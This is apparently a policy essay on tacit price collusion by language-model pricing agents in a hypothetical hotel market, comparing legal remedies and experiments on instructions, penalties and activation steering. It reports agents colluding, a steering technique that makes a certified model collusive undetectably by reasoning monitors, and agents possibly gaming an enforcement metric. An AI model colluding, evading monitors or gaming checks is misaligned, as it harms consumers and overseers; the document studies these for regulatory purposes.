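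The definition is hard to write because it can't cover every program that lowers its price after a rival does. In a two-hotel market near the competitive price, a hotel maximizing only that night's profit should cut its price by about 42 cents for every dollar its rival cuts, according to the demand formula. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents cut theirs by about ten cents at most. A ban on responding to price cuts would therefore catch the competing hotel more readily than the GPT-4 agents. A workable definition would have to single out cuts deeper than the night's profit justifies, which requires an estimate of demand.

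Hotels could fairly object that they don't know whether their copy has the banned property. The best reply is that they can run the test before the copy sets any prices. They would have to repeat it whenever they changed the instructions or the vendor updated the model.

Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, discusses much simpler software. An online retailer can, with a few clicks, set up a program that copies a chosen competitor's price, adjusts it by a fixed amount and keeps the result between a floor and a ceiling. Schwartz calls such a program "gullible" if it follows the competitor's price without regard to anything else. Two booksellers on Amazon once used programs to price a book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of adjustments raised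 both prices by about 27 percent, and the book's price eventually reached $24 million.

Less absurd versions can do more harm. Suppose three of the four hotels use programs that instantly match the fourth's price. The fourth can't win guests by undercutting them, so it earns the most by charging $205, and the others follow. Only the fourth hotel has made a pricing decision, and it made that decision without agreeing to anything.

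The FTC alleges that Amazon took advantage of software like this. According to its complaint, a tool called Project Nessie predicted when other stores would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price, and kept it high if they did, which earned Amazon more than $1 billion. In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Schwartz points out that the FTC accuses only Amazon of an anticompetitive purpose, and that programs that follow price increases readily enough could keep prices high even if no one had such a purpose.

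Schwartz therefore proposes a duty of care requiring anyone who uses a pricing algorithm to make sure it is not unreasonably gullible. Schwartz considers antitrust law the wrong tool because stretching it to cover accidents would also threaten useful business conduct.

If courts applied this duty to language models, it could distinguish variant A from variant B, unlike Kaplow's, Sethi's and Harrington's proposals. A hotel in variant A that had tested its copy and set sensible limits could show that it had taken care. A manager in variant B who chose the model because its copies don't undercut one another would find it much harder to show this. The proposal's weakness is that "unreasonably" gives little guidance to a small seller that can't test anything. A court could reduce that problem by expecting less of a guesthouse than of a national chain.

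### Checks before the software sets a price

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for acting earlier, by barring AI agents that reason step by step from making market decisions until they pass a test of their behaviour. The law would presume that a firm using such an agent intended to collude, and the firm would have to show that the agent competes. In both variants A and B, the hotels could not let the model set prices until it passed the test.

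The paper does not design a full test but sets out what one would need:

- The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
- Examiners must judge the prices and profits that the agent achieves, not its reasoning. The agent has to price close to the competitive level, because low profits can also come from pricing far too high.
- The agent must face varied opponents, including copies of itself and agents known to compete or collude.
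- The certificate covers one fixed set of instructions. Adding to them, or training the model further, cancels it.

Hotels would find the last two conditions hard to meet. In Lee's markets, Claude's results varied widely depending on which models it faced, so an examiner would have to decide which results count. Fish and colleagues changed GPT-4's prices substantially by rewording its instructions, which supports tying the certificate to exact wording. But then four hotels with their own instructions would need four certificates, and each hotel would need a new one whenever it changed its instructions.

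Certification would be easier to defend if developers had a dependable way to make a model pass, and the same paper tests one. The researchers took ten simulated markets and replayed each from every round to see which moments led to higher or lower profits later. They recorded the model's internal activity at the 50 moments that raised profits most and the 50 that lowered them most, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. They then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the model's activity as it wrote. This *steering* lowered the average price from $167 to $149 in the two-firm market used throughout these experiments, where the competitive price is $147. It also worked on most of the other models they tried.

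Steering in the opposite direction raised the price to $177. Other language models that read the agent's reasoning could not tell the difference, and one put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent whatever the agent was doing. A firm could therefore make a certified model collusive without leaving signs in its reasoning. The paper concludes that a certified adjustment must be hard to reverse.

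The paper also answers the complaint that certification holds machines to a stricter standard than people. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is difficult and unstable for them, and that AI agents remove the difficulty. This overstates how rare tacit collusion among people is, since the Martha's Vineyard petrol stations kept their margins high for five years. A better argument for certification is that it answers Turner's objection about remedies, because a regulator can refuse to certify a program.

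Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced a narrower measure, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, in January 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers of Congress pass it first. The bill would presume an agreement when competitors share confidential data through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. It would also ban the use of rivals' confidential data in such algorithms, require firms to disclose that an algorithm sets their prices, and let enforcers audit the algorithm.

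The presumption would make variant D much easier to prove. It would not affect variants A and B, where the copies use public rates, although an audit could at least establish what the copies were doing. Requiring each hotel to name its model publicly would have the awkward side effect of showing all four that they shared one, and variant A would then start to look like variant B.

### Duties on vendors and limits on shared models

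Hovenkamp would treat some vendors of pricing software as managers of a cartel. *Cartel Management Services*, an article with Thibault Schrepel due out in 2027, takes its name from this idea. To find the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit, a manager needs to know their costs and how sales respond to price. Subscribers give the vendor this information, so the vendor can calculate the price better than they can. The vendor sells no rooms, but Hovenkamp does not see this as a problem because the Sherman Act "does not specify who must do the agreeing".

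This is more a reading of existing law than a change to it, and it has little effect on variants A and B because the developer of a general-purpose model hasn't asked the hotels to commit to anything about prices. Hovenkamp does consider the case easy when the provider controls its customers' pricing. A vendor whose finished agents post prices for all four hotels comes close to doing that, but a hotel that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model still controls its own pricing.

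Another approach would limit how many competing firms one model may serve. Keppo and colleagues come closest to this by suggesting that regulators encourage rivals to use different kinds of algorithm. In their tests, prices averaged 22 percent above the competitive level with two copies of a language model. When they paired the language model with a Q-learning program, an older type that learns by trial and error, prices averaged 8 percent above the competitive level if the program was still learning and 2 percent above it if the program had stopped.

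The difference in kind seems to have mattered, since replacing one copy with a smaller version of the same language model had barely changed the price. A simple cap on how many competitors may use the same model could therefore fail to keep prices down. If the cap were two hotels per town, two could choose Claude and two Gemini, the mixture that raised prices in Lee's experiment. The vendor would also have to know which of its customers compete with one another.

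The table compares what each proposal would mean for hotels that have not communicated or shared data.

| Proposal | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge pricing by its economic result | Liable if the evidence shows coordinated pricing | The same |
| Treat adopting a collusive algorithm as an agreement | Liable if tests show that the model colludes | The same |
| Ban programs with collusive properties | Liable if the copy has those properties | The same |
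| Duty of care for users | Probably not liable if the hotel tested its copy | Probably liable |
| Certification before use | The hotel must wait until the model passes | The same |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act | No presumption of agreement, but disclosure and audits | The same |
| Treat the vendor as a cartel manager | Little effect without a commitment on prices | Little effect, unless the vendor also sought commitments |

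### Instructing the software not to collude

Much of this would be unnecessary if a hotel could solve the problem by adding a sentence to its copy's instructions. Three studies have tested this in the two-firm market. The first two rows below come from Keppo and colleagues, the next two from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, and the last from Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), where the added text warned that somebody was monitoring the market.

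| Model | Average price without the added text | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | $231 | $104 |
| GPT-5-mini, with one copy unable to see its rival's past prices | $209 | $144 |
| GPT-5.4 | $155 | $147 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a small version with 7 billion parameters | $167 | $190 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $173 | $158 |

Only GPT-5.4 settled at the competitive price, the outcome a competition authority would want. GPT-5-mini set prices 29 percent below that, barely above the $100 cost of a room. By the demand formula, each hotel would then earn about $2 per potential guest, compared with $22 under ordinary competition. Hotels could not pay their mortgages on that and would soon drop the instruction.

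GPT-5-mini may not have been responding to the idea of collusion. Two copies also priced 29 percent below the competitive level when Keppo and colleagues told them to ignore future profit and didn't mention collusion. In the simplest textbook model of price competition, firms sell identical products and competition drives the price down to cost. The copies may have been aiming for that price in a market where the model doesn't apply. Each figure comes from only five runs.

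When the researchers told the small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion, the average price instead rose by $23 and profits fell, so hotels and guests would both have been worse off. Adding an explanation of how cartels work raised the price to $207. The researchers think the extra text confused the model, and the better result with GPT-5.4 supports this view.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that a written ban made little difference. In the paper's market, two firms each make two products and decide how much of each to produce. They can collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers graded the division from none to severe by comparing each market with the competitive outcome. A market counted as severe if, for example, one firm's dominance of a product was more than 80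 percent above the competitive benchmark.

With no ban, 50 percent of 90 runs ended in severe market division. When the instructions included a notice prohibiting collusion, market division and restricting output, 44 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The notice's effect differed greatly between models. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, it lowered the score for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

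Keppo and colleagues' experiment also used GPT-5 Mini, which cut its prices almost to cost there, so the choice of model can't explain why the two studies disagree. The task probably matters more. An agent told not to collude can comply by charging less if it sets a single price, but it has no such obvious option if it divides its output between two products. In one sample prompt from the two-product study, one product costs the firm $40 a unit and the other $50, so concentrating on the cheaper one looks like ordinary good business. The notice also told each agent to maximize its own firm's profit, and nothing happened to an agent that ignored the ban.

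Regulators should be cautious about accepting an anti-collusion instruction as proof of compliance, because the same instruction can work, overshoot or backfire depending on the model and the decision. A hotel can test the instruction on its own copy before relying on it, but a regulator may find it hard to verify which instructions the hotel uses from day to day.

### Penalties and outside enforcement

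Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had much more success with penalties. In a third version of their market, a separate program checked the firms' output every round for signs of market division. It first warned a firm. If the pattern continued, it took 35 percent of the firm's profit for the round, then 75 percent, then all of it, and it could suspend the firm from the market. Firms could earn back good standing. Severe market division fell to 5.6 percent of runs, and the average severity fell for all six combinations of models.

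The reasoning behind this is the ordinary economics of deterrence. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, collusion does not pay when

*p* × *S* ≥ the extra profit from colluding

Each of the four hotels gains about $12 per potential guest by charging $205 instead of $133. If a night of collusion had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a penalty, each hotel's penalty would have to be at least $120 per potential guest to offset that gain, or $120,000 on a night with 1,000 potential guests.

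The enforcement result has weaknesses. The checking program looked for the same kinds of concentration and specialization that the researchers used to score the outcome, so the agents may have learned to satisfy the measure without competing harder. A similar program that penalized hotels for charging identical prices might only teach the copies to charge $203, $204, $206 and $207. The notices also advised each firm to diversify across products, so the agents received more specific guidance as well as fines. Enforcement was also frequent, with 427 fines over the 90 runs and at least one warning or penalty in 81 of them.

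Garra tested a form of expected damages that more closely resembles a lawsuit. Each round, a formula estimated the chance of detection from how far prices were above the competitive level. It multiplied that chance by the firm's accumulated overcharge and deducted the result from the firm's profit. With a 5 percent chance of detection and an accumulated overcharge of $100, for example, the deduction would be $5. Nobody told the agents about the formula, so they saw only that high prices had become less profitable. Their notes contain no clear sign that they worked out the formula.

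Under the instructions that had produced the highest prices, the average price fell from $173 to $151, close to the competitive price of $147. The warning about monitoring had lowered it only to $158. Garra ran each version seven times with one model, so the order of these results is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Small penalties don't always work. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another language model acted as a warden, told to keep prices low while fining the firms as little as possible. Its fines came to about 4 percent of profits, and the average price fell only from $167 to $164. With three firms, the price was higher with the warden than without it. Garra's deductions were also under 5 percent of profits by the end of the runs. The two studies used different models, but another likely reason for the different results is that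 Garra's deductions rose predictably with the overcharge, while the warden set each fine by its own judgement. Garra cites earlier theory by Harrington that is consistent with this explanation, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

Real antitrust penalties come years after the conduct. A copy given only the last hundred nights of prices and profits would have no data connecting a $205 price to a judgment three years later. Courts can still deter the hotel's managers, who can change the instructions or the model, but courts can't expect the copy to learn from a verdict the way Garra's agents learned from smaller profits. To reproduce the experimental result, a regulator would have to monitor prices continuously and deduct money almost at once, which would leave little time for a hearing.

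Garra's most effective measure was adding a third seller, which chose prices at random around $147 without trying to undercut the others. The two original firms' average price fell to $133, below the competitive price of $138 for a market with such a seller. A competition authority can't open a hotel to lower prices at the others, and prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily good. But a town that refuses planning permission for new hotels may be giving up a better remedy than legal action could provide.

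### What the rules might cost

Schwartz notes that pricing software can respond immediately to changes in supply, demand and spare capacity, which keeps prices closer to what the market requires. A rule that deters hotels from using it would lose this benefit even in towns where the software sets competitive prices.

The sample market gives a rough idea of the stakes. If all four hotels charge $205 instead of $133, guests lose about $66 per potential guest, counting both the higher price and the value of the stays they give up. The hotels together gain about $48 of that, and the remaining $18 benefits nobody.

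Suppose the software also lowers the cost of providing a room by $5. If the hotels compete, they pass nearly all of that saving on to guests through lower prices. Banning the software outright would then help guests, on average, if the software had more than about a 7 percent chance of leading to the monopoly price. Counting the hotels' profits as well raises the threshold to about 27 percent. Both figures come from the demand formula and leave out the cost of enforcing the ban. A larger saving, or a smaller price increase from collusion, would weaken the case for a ban.

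None of these proposals would ban all pricing software, which is the crudest option. A rule that removes only the collusive behaviour could keep the $5 saving as well as the lower price, but it requires courts to separate an algorithm's useful features from its collusive ones, as Sethi claims they can. One added instruction brought GPT-5.4's price to the competitive level, which gives that claim some support. With the small DeepSeek model, instructions failed and only steering its internal activity worked. A hotel that rents a model over the internet usually can't do that, but the vendor can, so it would often make more sense to place a duty to make the model compete on the vendor than on the hotel.
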